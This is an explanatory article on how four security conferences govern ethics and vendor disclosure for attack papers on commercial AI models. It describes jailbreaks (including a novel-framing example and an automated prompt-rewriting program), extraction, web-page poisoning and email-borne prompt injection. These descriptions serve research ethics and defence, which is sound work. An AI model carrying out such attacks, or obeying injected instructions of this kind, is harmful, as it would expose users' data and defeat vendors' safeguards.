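# Security conference disclosure and ethics rules for machine learning attack papers

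## The four conferences and where their ethics rules came from

USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) are the four leading academic conferences in computer security. Some of the papers they publish are attack papers, which show how to make a system fail or leak. These systems used to be mostly networks, operating systems and browsers, but they now include commercial models, which are AI models that a company offers to customers, usually through a website or a programming interface (API). An attack paper can help the vendor, meaning the company or maintainer responsible for the model, repair a flaw, but it can also give working instructions to people who want to exploit it. For this reason, all four conferences have rules on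 research ethics and on warning vendors, and all four can reject a technically sound paper on ethical grounds.

Acceptance matters because computer scientists publish their main results at conferences more than in journals. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, chose these four as the highest-ranked security venues in the CORE ranking of computer science conferences. They also regard the four as places where the field forms its norms, which smaller venues often adopt. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, counted 1,154 papers across the four conferences' 2024 editions. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020, which has increased competition for places.

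### One review cycle

The first cycle for USENIX Security '27 followed the usual order of events. Authors had to register a title, an author list and a tentative abstract by August 18, 2026, and submit the paper a week later. They had three more days to upload the artifact, which is the code, data, prompts or models behind the results. The program committee, a large group of researchers under two or more program chairs, reviews the papers, which carry no author names. The chairs can also issue a desk rejection, which dismisses a paper without full review, for instance because it breaks a submission rule or cites references that do not exist.

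Early rejections were due on October 6, six weeks after submission. Authors whose papers remained under review could submit rebuttals to their reviews between November 5 and 12, and decisions were due on December 3. USENIX accepts some papers outright and others on condition that the authors make limited changes, which a committee member called a shepherd has to approve by December 15. Final versions are due on January 14, 2027. USENIX then posts the papers on its website, unless the authors ask it to hold theirs back until the symposium opens on August 11. An attack paper from this cycle may therefore become public about five months after submission, or almost a year after if its authors ask for the delay.

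NDSS lets authors discuss the paper with their reviewers online around the rebuttal, and its "major revision" outcome gives them three or four weeks to run new experiments. The ACM CCS 2026 *Call for Papers* describes a set of tracks that work as separate small conferences, each with its own chairs and committee. The *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, to be held in 2027, allows only acceptance or rejection. It publishes a short review with every accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns.

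Rejection delays publication at all four conferences. Authors generally cannot resubmit a paper rejected after review to the next cycle of the same edition, and IEEE S&P makes them wait one year from the original submission. A rejection on ethical grounds therefore causes a long delay even when the authors could fix the problem in a week.

### Attacks on AI models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, but then explain it when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches an apprentice.

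Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or copying its behavior, by querying it. Someone could send a paid API several hundred thousand questions, record the answers and train a cheaper imitation on them. Training-data extraction means recovering the material the model learned from. A tester might prompt a model until it prints the real telephone number of a private person whose web page was in the training set. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes both as privacy attacks, although the first exposes a company's property and the second may expose a stranger's personal details.

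In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters data that a model learns from, or looks up while answering, so that the model misbehaves later. For example, an attacker could edit a public web page that a developer is likely to collect for training, so that the finished model recommends a malicious software package whenever a user asks about a certain task. NIST traces the first poisoning attacks to work on worm detection in 2006 and on spam filtering in 2008, before any of the four conferences had a written ethics rule.

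### Coordinated disclosure

A researcher who has found a flaw can publish it at once, keep quiet, or tell the vendor first. Publishing at once puts pressure on the vendor and lets users take precautions, but attackers can also use the paper before a fix is available. Keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw and gives the vendor little reason to fix it.

Coordinated disclosure is the compromise that security researchers adopted. The researcher tells the vendor privately (vendor notification), allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The time between notification and publication, often 90 days, is called the disclosure window. A fixed window gives the vendor time to work before attackers learn the details, but keeps the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely by doing nothing. The organizers of IEEE S&P defend the practice on the grounds that warning the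 vendor will protect users "in nearly every case".

The bargain makes most sense where the vendor can repair the flaw, which for ordinary software usually means a patch. Repairs are less certain in machine learning. NIST notes that the widely used algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers have, and that many defenses are in use because they appear to work, so a new attack may defeat them.

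### From botnets to the Menlo Report

In the 2000s the conferences dealt with ethics informally. Program committees were small enough to meet in one room and discuss every submission, and people who were there told Hantke and colleagues that ethics was "an implicit question for the reviewers". Hantke's group interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior researchers who had chaired committees or tracks, and read 99 calls for papers going back to 1998.

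Research on botnets, networks of computers that a criminal has infected and controls remotely, unsettled this arrangement. A researcher who infiltrates a botnet can learn how it spreads and how to stop it, but the infected machines belong to victims who have not consented. In 2009 network researchers published the first papers on whether such infiltration was acceptable, and proposed standards for it. Studies of leaked personal data raised similar questions. The USENIX Association held workshops on research ethics around 2010, which one of Hantke's interviewees remembered as "the kick-off for the Menlo Report".

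David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally were the lead authors of *The Menlo Report* (2012), which grew out of sixteen months of workshops and meetings with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. The department invited comments on a draft in December 2011, and Dittrich and Kenneally amended the text in August 2012. They started from the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American statement of ethics for medical and behavioral research, and took over its three principles:

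- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and researchers also respect those who are affected without being the target of the study.
- Beneficence: researchers assess harms and benefits systematically, then keep the harms as small and the benefits as large as they can.
- Justice: the burdens and benefits of research fall fairly across the people it touches.

Dittrich and Kenneally added respect for law and public interest to the Belmont principles. Under this principle, researchers check whether their work is legal, are open about their methods and are accountable for what they do. The idea was already implicit in the Belmont Report, but Dittrich and Kenneally thought it needed stating because a single network study can fall under the conflicting laws of several countries and involve people the researcher cannot identify.

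For attack papers, the more important step concerned which research needs ethical scrutiny. US regulations protect "human subjects", which roughly means living people whom a researcher interacts with to gather data about them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Much security research has no such subjects, but an experiment on a medical implant or a power station's controls can still hurt someone. *The Menlo Report* therefore proposed looking for "human-harming potential" instead. It also counted criminals among the readers of scientific literature, and warned that publishing details of a vulnerability can do more harm than the research does good. On that view, the decision to publish needs its own ethical justification, separate from that of the experiment.

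USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention ethics in its call for papers, in 2013, with a single sentence. USENIX's *Submitting Papers* page for that year told authors who had experimented on human subjects, or analyzed non-public data about them, to disclose whether an ethics board had reviewed the work and to discuss how they had treated the participants. Authors who had attacked software without involving human participants had nothing to disclose. NDSS added ethics to its call in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS did so in 2017. IEEE S&P was the first of the four to refer to *The Menlo Report* by name, in 2022, ten years after the report appeared. Some of Hantke's interviewees had found the report not very "actionable" and too tied to the problems of its day.

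Authors began to write about ethics more often. Hantke and colleagues searched the papers of all four conferences from 2000 onward and found almost no ethics vocabulary until the late 2000s. By 2024 it appeared in 22.3% of papers, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX Security. The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise may reflect more studies with human participants.

### The hypocrite commits paper

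Most researchers connect today's rules with a study unrelated to AI. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, wanted to know whether a malicious contributor could hide a vulnerability in a helpful correction to open-source software. They chose the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, whose maintainers review changes that outsiders email to them.

Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, explained that they searched the kernel for places where a serious bug needed only one more condition to become real. They wrote three patches, each under five lines, that addressed a genuine minor bug but also supplied the missing condition. In a report that Cook (2021) discussed on the kernel mailing list, the Linux Foundation's advisory board dated the patch emails to August 2020 and recorded that the senders used false identities. Wu and Lu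 said they revealed the hidden bug as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, and sent a correct version in its place. No flawed patch entered the kernel. The researchers conceded that they had wasted the maintainers' time.

The researchers had not asked permission. They later explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that maintainers who knew of the study would have been looking for the bad patches. Anyone who tests a defense that relies on people faces this problem. The IEEE S&P committee later said that the researchers could have learned at least as much, with far less risk, from a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project.

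Four reviewers read the paper for IEEE S&P 2021 and rated it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly raised a possible ethical concern. The program chairs later wrote on the committee's behalf, "We acknowledge that we missed it" (IEEE S&P, 2021). The full committee never discussed the paper because the reviewers agreed and the pandemic ruled out a physical meeting.

Objections began in November 2020, when the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter. The program chairs asked them to consult their university's institutional review board (IRB), the body that oversees human-subjects research at an American university. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and was therefore outside its jurisdiction. The reviewers and chairs kept the paper in the program because of that decision.

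In April 2021 a separate project by the same group revived the dispute, and this time the whole committee investigated. It found that the board had not received enough detail about the experiment. Members could not agree on whether the maintainers had been human subjects in the strict sense, but they concluded that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected and had failed to balance risk against benefit, both contrary to *The Menlo Report*. They also found the paper's account of its experiments ambiguous and in places misleading, because the maintainers had rejected the flawed patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the planted bugs. The chairs were preparing a vote on retraction when Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on April 26. They wrote that they had experimented on the kernel community without proper consent and did not want others to take the study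 as a model.

The review board had answered only a narrow question about jurisdiction, but the conference treated the reply as ethical clearance. The board also relied solely on the researchers' own description and ruled after the experiment was over. The IEEE S&P chairs added that many researchers outside the United States have no such board, and that existing boards may know nothing about matters like vulnerability disclosure. Attack papers on AI models are even further from what boards usually review. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from a personal account normally enrolls no human subjects, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that boards may decline to review work on vulnerabilities for that reason.

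IEEE S&P promised that, for 2022, reviewers would get a checkbox to flag ethical concerns and a standing committee would examine every flagged paper, including those a review board had already approved. Hantke and colleagues date the first research ethics committees to that year, at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security. The USENIX Security chairs asked 15 experienced committee members to look at papers that reviewers had flagged. NDSS later set up its own committee, called an Ethics Review Board, while CCS leaves such cases to its track chairs.

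How much one paper was responsible for these changes is debatable. Nine of the 20 people Hantke's group interviewed mentioned it. One of them, a senior researcher, thought it was no more than "a catalyst" and pointed to a broader rise in ethical sensitivity across society. Five interviewees said formal procedures were needed because the conferences had grown too large for chairs to oversee everything.

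By 2025, NDSS and USENIX Security had joined IEEE S&P in referring authors to *The Menlo Report*. The Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, has not replaced it. IEEE S&P and NDSS still recommend it in their 2027 calls for papers.

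## What each conference requires of an attack paper

The four conferences publish their ethics rules in their calls for papers and revise them often. Half of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that individual conferences change their guidelines from year to year. IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS have published rules for their 2027 editions. USENIX released its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* in July 2026. The CCS rules below come from the call for the November 2026 conference, and the 2027 chairs may change them.

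| Conference | Must the paper have an ethics section? | Must authors notify the vendor? | By when? | What happens otherwise? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Authors complete an ethics field at registration; accepted papers add a section | Yes | Preferably before submission, and no later than the rebuttal deadline | Reviewers may treat it as a reason to reject | Program chairs, on the advice of the research ethics committee |
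| USENIX Security '27 | No, but USENIX strongly encourages one | No explicit rule; the 2026 guidelines, now a suggested resource, expect it | No date in the call; as soon as authors find the flaw under the 2026 guidelines | Possible rejection on ethical grounds | Program co-chairs and program committee |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Yes, if the paper raises potential ethical concerns | Yes, unless authors justify a delay (USENIX 2026 policy) | As soon as authors find the flaw | Desk rejection if a required section is missing; possible rejection for unjustified delay | Track chairs |
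| NDSS 2027 | No | Authors should report notification, or a plan for it, if the flaw is "potentially high-impact" | No date | The chairs contact the authors; possible rejection | Program committee, after its Ethics Review Board checks flagged papers |

### Who has to write an ethics section

USENIX has changed its requirements most often. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) for the 2025 symposium required every paper to discuss ethics, even if the authors thought the subject did not apply. Authors got one extra page for this discussion and a statement about their artifacts. On the submission website, they had to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines, that they believed their research was ethical, and that their plans for after publication were ethical too.

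For 2026, USENIX also required every paper to include a separate appendix of up to one page titled "Ethical Considerations". Authors had to analyze how the research and its publication might affect each group with a stake in it, or justify using another method. The chairs could desk-reject a paper if the appendix was missing, inadequate, or incorrectly titled.

For 2027, USENIX only recommends the appendix. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and authors who don't discuss ethics adequately may be asked for more information. The organizers expect papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and they want authors and reviewers to focus their effort on research with new or substantial risks.

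USENIX lists the change without explaining it, but interviews by Hantke and colleagues suggest some reasons. A former program chair said of the mandatory section that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of desk rejections. Two junior researchers described copying phrases from other papers or having a language model write the section. Six interviewees doubted that some kinds of paper, such as those on cryptography or the analysis of code on one's own computer, needed a long discussion.

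The rule also had support. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section made them reflect on their research. The main argument for making it compulsory was that the worst ethical problems tend to come from authors who do not realize that ethics is relevant to their work. An optional section would not prompt those authors to consider ethics. This concern applies to papers on AI models, because a researcher may see a jailbreak as a curious chatbot behavior rather than a flaw in a product with millions of users.

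ACM CCS made its rules stricter in 2026. In 2025 it had a single sentence on the subject, which required authors whose papers might raise ethical concerns to convince reviewers that they had followed proper procedures, such as approval from a review board or "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. In 2026 it required a separate appendix for papers that raise such concerns, and told authors to include one if in doubt. Its examples were human subjects, user data and "real-world vulnerability analysis". The organizers warned that they would desk-reject papers that broke this rule.

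Under this arrangement, theorists don't have to write a pointless page, but authors have to recognize when their own paper raises a concern. That should be easy for most attacks on commercial models, because an attack on a product in use is a real-world vulnerability by any ordinary reading. The appendix does not count toward the page limit.

IEEE S&P 2026 required every paper to include a section called "Ethics considerations", even if it contained only the word "None". For 2027, the conference moved this requirement to a field that authors complete when they register the paper. They may still answer "None", but the organizers expect this to be rare and encourage authors to explain how they reached that conclusion. If a paper is accepted, its authors add an ethics section to the final version.

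Under the 2027 IEEE S&P rules, authors who develop new tools or technologies, including "new modes of attack", should also discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them to do harm. An author with a new jailbreak technique would therefore struggle to defend answering "None", even after notifying every vendor, because the technique may work on products that do not exist yet.

At NDSS, authors may leave out the ethics section if they believe their work raises no ethical questions. They must still anticipate the harm that the research or its publication could cause. The committee can reject a paper that fails to address such concerns, whatever its scientific merit, so authors who omit the section risk rejection if the reviewers disagree with them.

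### When authors must notify the vendor

IEEE S&P has the clearest deadline. Its 2025 call for papers, *46th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, did not require authors to notify vendors before submitting, and described a disclosure window of 45 to 90 days before publication as ethical. The lower figure came from the policy of CERT, which coordinates the reporting of software flaws, and the upper one from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. The paper had to describe the disclosure steps its authors had taken or planned to take.

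For 2026, IEEE S&P dropped both figures and tied notification to the review process. It strongly recommended that authors notify vendors before submission. Authors who could not do so had to explain why, give their plan, and notify the vendor by the rebuttal deadline. If that was also impossible, they had to email the program chairs, who would allow a longer delay only in exceptional cases. IEEE S&P kept these rules for 2027.

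The organizers say the deadline exists because IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance. A conference with conditional acceptance could accept an attack paper on the condition that vendors are notified. IEEE S&P reviewers instead have to judge the authors' conduct from the submission and the rebuttal. The wording allows them to reject a paper that misses the notification deadline but does not require them to.

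The IEEE S&P rule covers software and hardware flaws and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems". That is broad enough to include a flaw in a commercial model, although this part of the call does not mention models.

In its guidelines for 2025, USENIX told researchers to notify the vendor as soon as they discover a flaw, since an attacker could find it independently and endanger users. Researchers could wait only if they had "strong and convincing reasons" and showed that the delay served users or the public. Wanting to finish the experiments or secure an acceptance first would not meet that standard.

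USENIX repeated this passage for 2026 almost word for word, but added that authors had to name the parties they had notified and report what came of it. In 2025, a paper could be rejected or sent back for revision if its authors had not notified the vendor and gave no good reason. USENIX abolished major revisions for 2026, which left rejection as the only possible penalty.

When a flaw affects many organizations at once, USENIX also suggests in its guidelines that authors consider working through a body that coordinates disclosure, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in addition to or instead of contacting the vendors. This could matter for a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' chatbots.

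The ACM CCS ethics rules give responsible disclosure as an example of a step that reduces harm, but set no deadline for it. For detailed guidance, CCS follows the USENIX 2026 policy, which says authors should notify the vendor at once. An author who reads only the CCS page could easily miss this.

NDSS asks for the least. If a paper reports a "potentially high-impact vulnerability", its authors should describe their disclosure or at least discuss their plan for it. NDSS sets no deadline for disclosure and does not define high impact. For ordinary software, researchers often estimate impact from what an attacker gains, such as full control of a server. Impact is harder to judge when a chatbot writes an insulting poem or gives chemistry advice that is also available in a library, and NDSS leaves that judgment to authors and reviewers.

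### Who can reject the paper

The IEEE S&P research ethics committee may suggest that the program chairs reject a flagged paper. At NDSS, the Ethics Review Board checks flagged papers, but the program committee reserves the right to reject them. For 2027, USENIX leaves the decision to the co-chairs and the program committee.

Track chairs at CCS handle ethical review within their own specialties, according to Hantke and colleagues. A jailbreak paper in the machine learning track therefore goes to chairs who know how such attacks work and how vendors usually respond. But the chairs of another track may judge a similar disclosure delay differently, and nobody outside the tracks is assigned to keep their ethics decisions consistent.

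Decisions differ between conferences. One interviewee in the same study had seen one of the four reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Many interviewees wanted shared, stable standards, partly because authors often resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference and then have to rewrite the ethics section for different rules.

### How far the 2026 USENIX guidelines still bind

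USENIX Security '27 accepts papers for its second cycle until January 26, 2027. USENIX does not tell authors to notify vendors anywhere in the call for papers. The call mentions vendor notification only in the anonymity rules, which permit authors to disclose flaws to vendors or the public during review. USENIX mentions the 2026 guidelines once, encouraging authors to consult them for examples of ethics sections, methods of analysis and other resources.

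Read literally, the 2027 call does not prohibit authors from submitting an attack that the vendor doesn't know about. The call also no longer includes the attestation that authors have read the ethics guidelines. One researcher who had chaired a research ethics committee told Hantke and colleagues that a conference may fairly reject papers over formal matters such as disclosure if its call states the requirement explicitly, because authors are responsible for reading the call. By that reasoning, USENIX could not fairly reject a 2027 paper only because its authors had not notified the vendor.

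Other parts of the call support a stricter reading. Reviewers must evaluate the implications of the research as well as its conduct, and the committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The call contains no other standard for judging a delay, so many reviewers will probably use the one that USENIX applied for the previous two years. USENIX's list of the main changes from 2026 includes only one change to ethics, the optional appendix. If the organizers had meant to abandon early notification, they would probably have listed that too.

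The original argument for early notification also holds under every edition's call, because an attacker can find the flaw while the committee is reading the paper.

The guidelines no longer seem to bind authors, but they still indicate what reviewers are likely to expect. Authors who have notified the vendor lose little by saying so in an optional appendix. Those who have not would do well to prepare the justification that USENIX required in 2026, since a reviewer may well ask for it. In 2026, authors knew that an unexplained delay could get their paper rejected. The main difference in 2027 is that the result is less predictable, because it depends more on who reviews the paper.

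CCS told its 2026 authors that it follows the same USENIX guidelines, which USENIX itself has reduced to recommended reading.

### Extra rules for machine learning papers

A paper on a commercial model must also fit the conference's scope. The organizers apply these rules early, so a paper that fails them may be rejected before anyone discusses its ethics.

USENIX names data poisoning, jailbreaks and model stealing (another term for model extraction) among the attacks it wants to publish. It also lists membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. But USENIX describes itself as a systems security venue and desk-rejects machine learning papers that it considers out of scope. Authors of papers on the security or privacy of machine learning must provide a threat model, which is a description of the attacker and of what the attacker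 can do. It has four parts:

- The attacker: for a jailbreak, this might be an ordinary subscriber who has no inside knowledge of the model.
- The threat surfaces, meaning the parts of the system that the attacker can reach, such as the chat window, the model behind it and a filter that screens the replies.
- Generality: whether the attack works beyond the case that the authors tested.
- Practicality: whether a real attacker could carry it out, given the cost, time and access it takes.

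An extraction attack may work in a laboratory but need so many paid queries that training a new model would be cheaper. A poisoning attack may succeed only if the attacker controls a tenth of the training data, which is unlikely when a company trains its model on much of the public web. Authors must state such conditions in the threat model, so reviewers can check whether the experiments match them.

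USENIX also directs some papers on attacking AI to other parts of the program. For example, one about an attack on a machine learning system that detects phishing websites belongs under web security, so that its reviewers understand the problem the system is supposed to solve.

ACM CCS uses the same four parts and adds further requirements. Its 2025 call had no such rule for machine learning papers. In 2026, CCS asked for threat models that could occur in practice. As an example of generality, it suggested showing that an attack works across different architectures or families of models. The evaluation also has to match the threat model. If the paper describes an attacker who sees only the chatbot's answers, experiments that use the model's internal probabilities do not support its claim. Authors who think their paper needs no threat model must justify this in the statement explaining their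 choice of track.

CCS also excludes papers that lack methodical rigor or present "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes". For example, a paper that only lists thirty prompts found by trial and error to get past a chatbot's safeguards would be out of scope. It would have a better chance if it identified what the successful prompts have in common, predicted which new ones should succeed, and tested the prediction on several models.

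This exclusion has a good scientific reason. A vendor can change a model at any time, so a list of prompts may be useless by the time of the conference, while an explanation of why they worked could help other vendors and later researchers. However, the rule is based on scientific value, so an author can't tell from a scope rejection whether the vendor needs to be notified. For example, a single prompt found by luck could reveal other customers' data, and the vendor would need to hear about it even though CCS would not publish it.

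The demand for generality is meant to improve the science, but it also makes coordinated disclosure more complicated. A researcher who tests one company's model has one vendor to notify. To show that an attack generalizes, the researcher may test models from five companies, each with its own reporting channel and its own view of whether the flaw matters. If one company fixes the flaw quickly and another ignores the report, the researcher has to choose a publication date that suits neither.

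NDSS filters papers by topic, though it doesn't require a four-part threat model. A subcommittee looks for submissions that fit the conference poorly, including those whose main contribution is to AI or machine learning, and these may be rejected without review. But NDSS welcomes papers on the security of systems based on AI and large language models. A paper showing how a malicious email makes an AI assistant send out a company's files would fit easily. One that only measures how often a chatbot refuses harmful questions might not, because it has little to do with networks or the systems around the model.

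IEEE S&P's 2027 call also has no four-part rule, but it requires anyone who uses or studies generative AI to complete a field called "Generative AI usage considerations" when they register the paper and to give reasons for their choice. IEEE S&P based this policy on one from SaTML, a smaller IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. A jailbreak paper falls under the policy even if its authors wrote every word themselves, because they studied a generative model. Breaking the policy is grounds for desk rejection, and the chairs may also ban all the authors from submitting for more than a year.

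This penalty is harsher than any IEEE S&P specifies for failing to notify a vendor. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the policy is also meant to deter authors who pass off machine-written text as research. But a team that met all its obligations to the vendor could still have its paper rejected because of a problem with a form.

### One jailbreak paper under four sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of conference matters. Three researchers have written a program that repeatedly rewrites a forbidden request until a chatbot answers it. The program succeeds with most requests on one company's commercial model. They have not told the company and plan to do so once a conference accepts their paper. The paper mentions this plan in one sentence of the conclusion and has no ethics section. None of the four calls settles whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability,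 but in this case the reviewers think it does.

IEEE S&P's registration form has a field on ethics, which researchers must complete before they submit. They can submit before notifying the affected company, but they must explain in detail how they plan to notify it and why they have waited. One sentence is not enough. The timing is a larger problem, because they must notify the company by the rebuttal deadline, before they know whether the conference will accept the paper. In the second cycle of the 2026 edition, IEEE S&P set the rebuttal deadline for February 17 and announced its decisions on March 9.

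The researchers can still save the paper by writing to the company before the rebuttal deadline. If they don't, the reviewers may reject it, and the researchers cannot resubmit it until a year after the original submission. They cannot avoid this by withdrawing the paper, because IEEE S&P does not allow withdrawal once authors have received their reviews.

For 2027, the committee assigns each paper one of two kinds of rebuttal. In the non-interactive kind, new material leads to immediate rejection. The rule is presumably meant for new experiments, so a sentence reporting that the team has now contacted the vendor should be harmless. But the call has no explicit exception for this, and a cautious team would ask the chairs first.

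The paper's lack of an ethics section breaks no rule at USENIX Security '27. Read literally, the call doesn't require the researchers to notify the company either. The paper does need a four-part threat model, and if the researchers tested an attack on only one model, they must explain how general it is. If the paper meets these requirements, the outcome depends on the reviewers, one of whom may ask why the researchers haven't notified the company. USENIX lets the committee work with authors during the review, so the researchers would probably get a chance to notify the company and report back in the rebuttal. But the committee could instead reject the paper on ethical grounds.

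A year earlier, USENIX might have desk-rejected the same manuscript for lacking an appendix. In that appendix, the researchers would have had to show that their delay was good for users. Waiting for acceptance benefits only the researchers, for instance by stopping the company from fixing the model before reviewers can check the results. They could perhaps argue that the company might block their accounts and prevent them from measuring how serious the problem is, but they would still have to explain why users were better off in the meantime.

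ACM CCS would be the hardest place for this paper. Because the attack concerns a real product, the paper needs an ethics appendix, and the organizers will desk-reject it without one. If that happened in the first cycle, the team would lose a few months, because CCS lets authors resubmit in the second cycle after an administrative rejection without reviews. With the appendix, the paper must still meet the USENIX 2026 standard, which requires a convincing reason to delay. CCS also forbids authors to withdraw a full paper before the final decision.

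Under the CCS scope rules, the researchers would also need to show that their automated search works on other models. The search is more methodical than a list of lucky prompts, but they have tested it on only one model. If they test more, they will have more vendors to notify, and their silence will be harder to defend.

NDSS would be the easiest conference if the paper gets past the topic filter. The researchers could improve their chances by attacking a complete product, including its filters and connected tools, rather than just the model. NDSS requires no ethics section, and it accepts a disclosure plan instead of completed disclosure, even for a high-impact flaw. The researchers have a plan, though a thin one. If the chairs have concerns, they will contact the authors, and a "major revision" decision would leave time to fix any problems. In the fall cycle for 2027, NDSS announced its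 decisions eleven weeks after the submission deadline. If the researchers had followed their plan, the reviewers would have known about the attack for much of that time while the company did not.

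## Testing a commercial model without causing harm

An experiment on a commercial model runs on a service that a company pays to operate and other customers are using. The company has usually not agreed to the experiment. Reviewers see the paper months later, when they can reject it but cannot undo any damage, so authors have to settle most of the ethical questions before they send the first query.

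### Rules for live systems

The 2026 USENIX guidelines cover tests of live services without informed consent, including "APIs that give access to otherwise non-public algorithms or models". Authors should run such a test only after carefully analyzing how it could affect the provider and the service's ordinary users. They should reduce even small risks by sending fewer queries or choosing another method, even if it is more difficult. Similar earlier work by other researchers is not enough to justify a test.

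The 2025 guidelines had the same rule, and authors had to explain why the experiment was necessary. For 2026, USENIX also asked which risks remained and why the authors could not remove them.

Under the IEEE S&P 2027 call for papers, authors who measure, test, exploit or otherwise interact with live systems they do not own should discuss in detail how they limited harm and disruption. The organizers' examples of harm include reading confidential information, overwriting data, wasting employees' time, and upsetting or confusing users. Paying for a subscription to a commercial model does not exempt researchers from this rule, because the company still owns the model. The 2026 call had no passage on live systems.

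Both conferences give authors a reason to do as much testing as possible on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The model runs on the laboratory's own machines, so testing it doesn't burden a provider or disturb other customers. Hantke and colleagues found that papers on security ethics often recommend controlled pre-tests of this kind. But a commercial product may have filters and training that the open-weight model lacks, so researchers who claim to break the product still need to send it some queries.

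### Harms to check before the first query

Paying the normal API price covers the computing that researchers use, but not the time of an employee who has to investigate why one account has sent thousands of questions about nerve agents. USENIX counts both staff effort and processor time as burdens on the provider. Researchers can keep the load small by spreading their queries over several days. Warning the company in advance would spare its staff an investigation, but it might also lead the company to block the account or change the model halfway through the measurements.

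A question typed into a chatbot normally affects only the person who typed it. The risk to other people is greater when the product stores what it reads or acts on it. An assistant that can send email might respond to a test prompt by writing to a real person. Researchers can avoid this by connecting the assistant only to accounts they created themselves, with invented contacts and files. OpenAI runs a program that pays for reports of safety problems, and its rules require anyone who tests a connection to another company's tool to comply with that company's terms as well (OpenAI, 2026).

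If a training-data extraction attack succeeds, the researchers hold a stranger's personal details. IEEE S&P expects authors who handle such data to explain in detail how they protected the people concerned. To verify an extracted telephone number, it is better to search for it in a public copy of the web pages that the model was probably trained on than to call it. Researchers can also avoid exposing anyone by training an open-weight model on records of invented people and counting how many records it repeats.

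Testing attacks can also harm the researchers. Judging whether a jailbreak worked often means reading threats, racial abuse or instructions for suicide. In 2025 USENIX told teams to consider their members' wellbeing carefully. In 2026 it asked them to describe what they did to protect it and which risks remained, and to show that the most junior members could make decisions that were right for them. A doctoral student may find it hard to refuse a task from their supervisor. The team can let each member opt out of particular topics without giving a reason, and have a program sort the model's answers so that people read only the doubtful ones.

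Some topics should be left out of the test. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues point out in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) that using AI to make sexual material involving children is illegal in the UK. A team can show that a safeguard fails without requesting such material.

### A query budget

The three researchers in the earlier example, whose program rewrites a forbidden request until a chatbot answers it, could calculate the maximum size of their experiment. If they have 400 forbidden requests and five rewriting methods, and allow 50 attempts for each combination, the program will send at most 400 × 5 × 50 = 100,000 queries.

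Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. For example, a provider might charge $3 per million tokens it receives and $15 per million it produces. At those prices, 100,000 queries of 600 tokens each would cost $180 and their 400-token answers would cost $600, for a total of $780. These prices are assumptions, and a real team would use the provider's current list.

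A pilot on an open-weight model can shrink this plan. The researchers compare all five methods on that model and keep the best one. If nearly every success comes within 20 attempts, they can stop at 20. They then test the commercial model on 100 of the 400 requests, chosen at random.

| | Original plan | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests × methods × attempts | 400 × 5 × 50 | 100 × 1 × 20 |
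| Maximum number of queries | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Maximum cost at the assumed prices | $780 | $15.60 |
| Margin of error for one method, if half the requests succeed | ±4.9 percentage points | ±9.8 percentage points |
| Successful answers to read, if half the requests succeed | 1,000 | 50 |

The margin of error comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of requests. Because of the square root, sending a quarter as many requests doubles the margin. A result of 50%, give or take ten points, is enough to show that a safeguard fails. It isn't enough to show that one company's model is five points safer than another's, so a team making that comparison has a reason to send more requests.

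The smaller test saves the laboratory only $764, but the provider receives 98,000 fewer hostile queries. At two minutes per answer, checking the successful attacks takes one person less than two hours instead of 33. To show that the attack generalizes, the team could repeat the smaller test on five companies' models and still send only a tenth of the queries it first planned for one.

Model extraction is harder to scale down, since the number of queries an attacker needs is often part of the result. Researchers can still develop the method on an open-weight model, where they can check the recovered parameters against the true ones. They can then recover a small part of the commercial model, just enough to show that the method works.

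### Why researchers poison copies

Poisoning a live data source can cause harm even when the sample is small. If researchers edit a real web page so that one company's chatbot will recommend a malicious package, people who read the page may install the package before any chatbot recommends it. Other companies may copy the page into their training data, and the researchers cannot recall those copies when they correct the page. The experiment would also be weak science because the researchers wouldn't know whether or when the company collected the page. They could wait a year for a new model and learn nothing if the attack failed.

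The hypocrite commits study is the nearest precedent. Wu and Lu withdrew each flawed patch before it was merged, and the IEEE S&P committee still faulted them. Someone who poisons a public web page usually cannot intervene in time, because automated collectors copy the page without notice.

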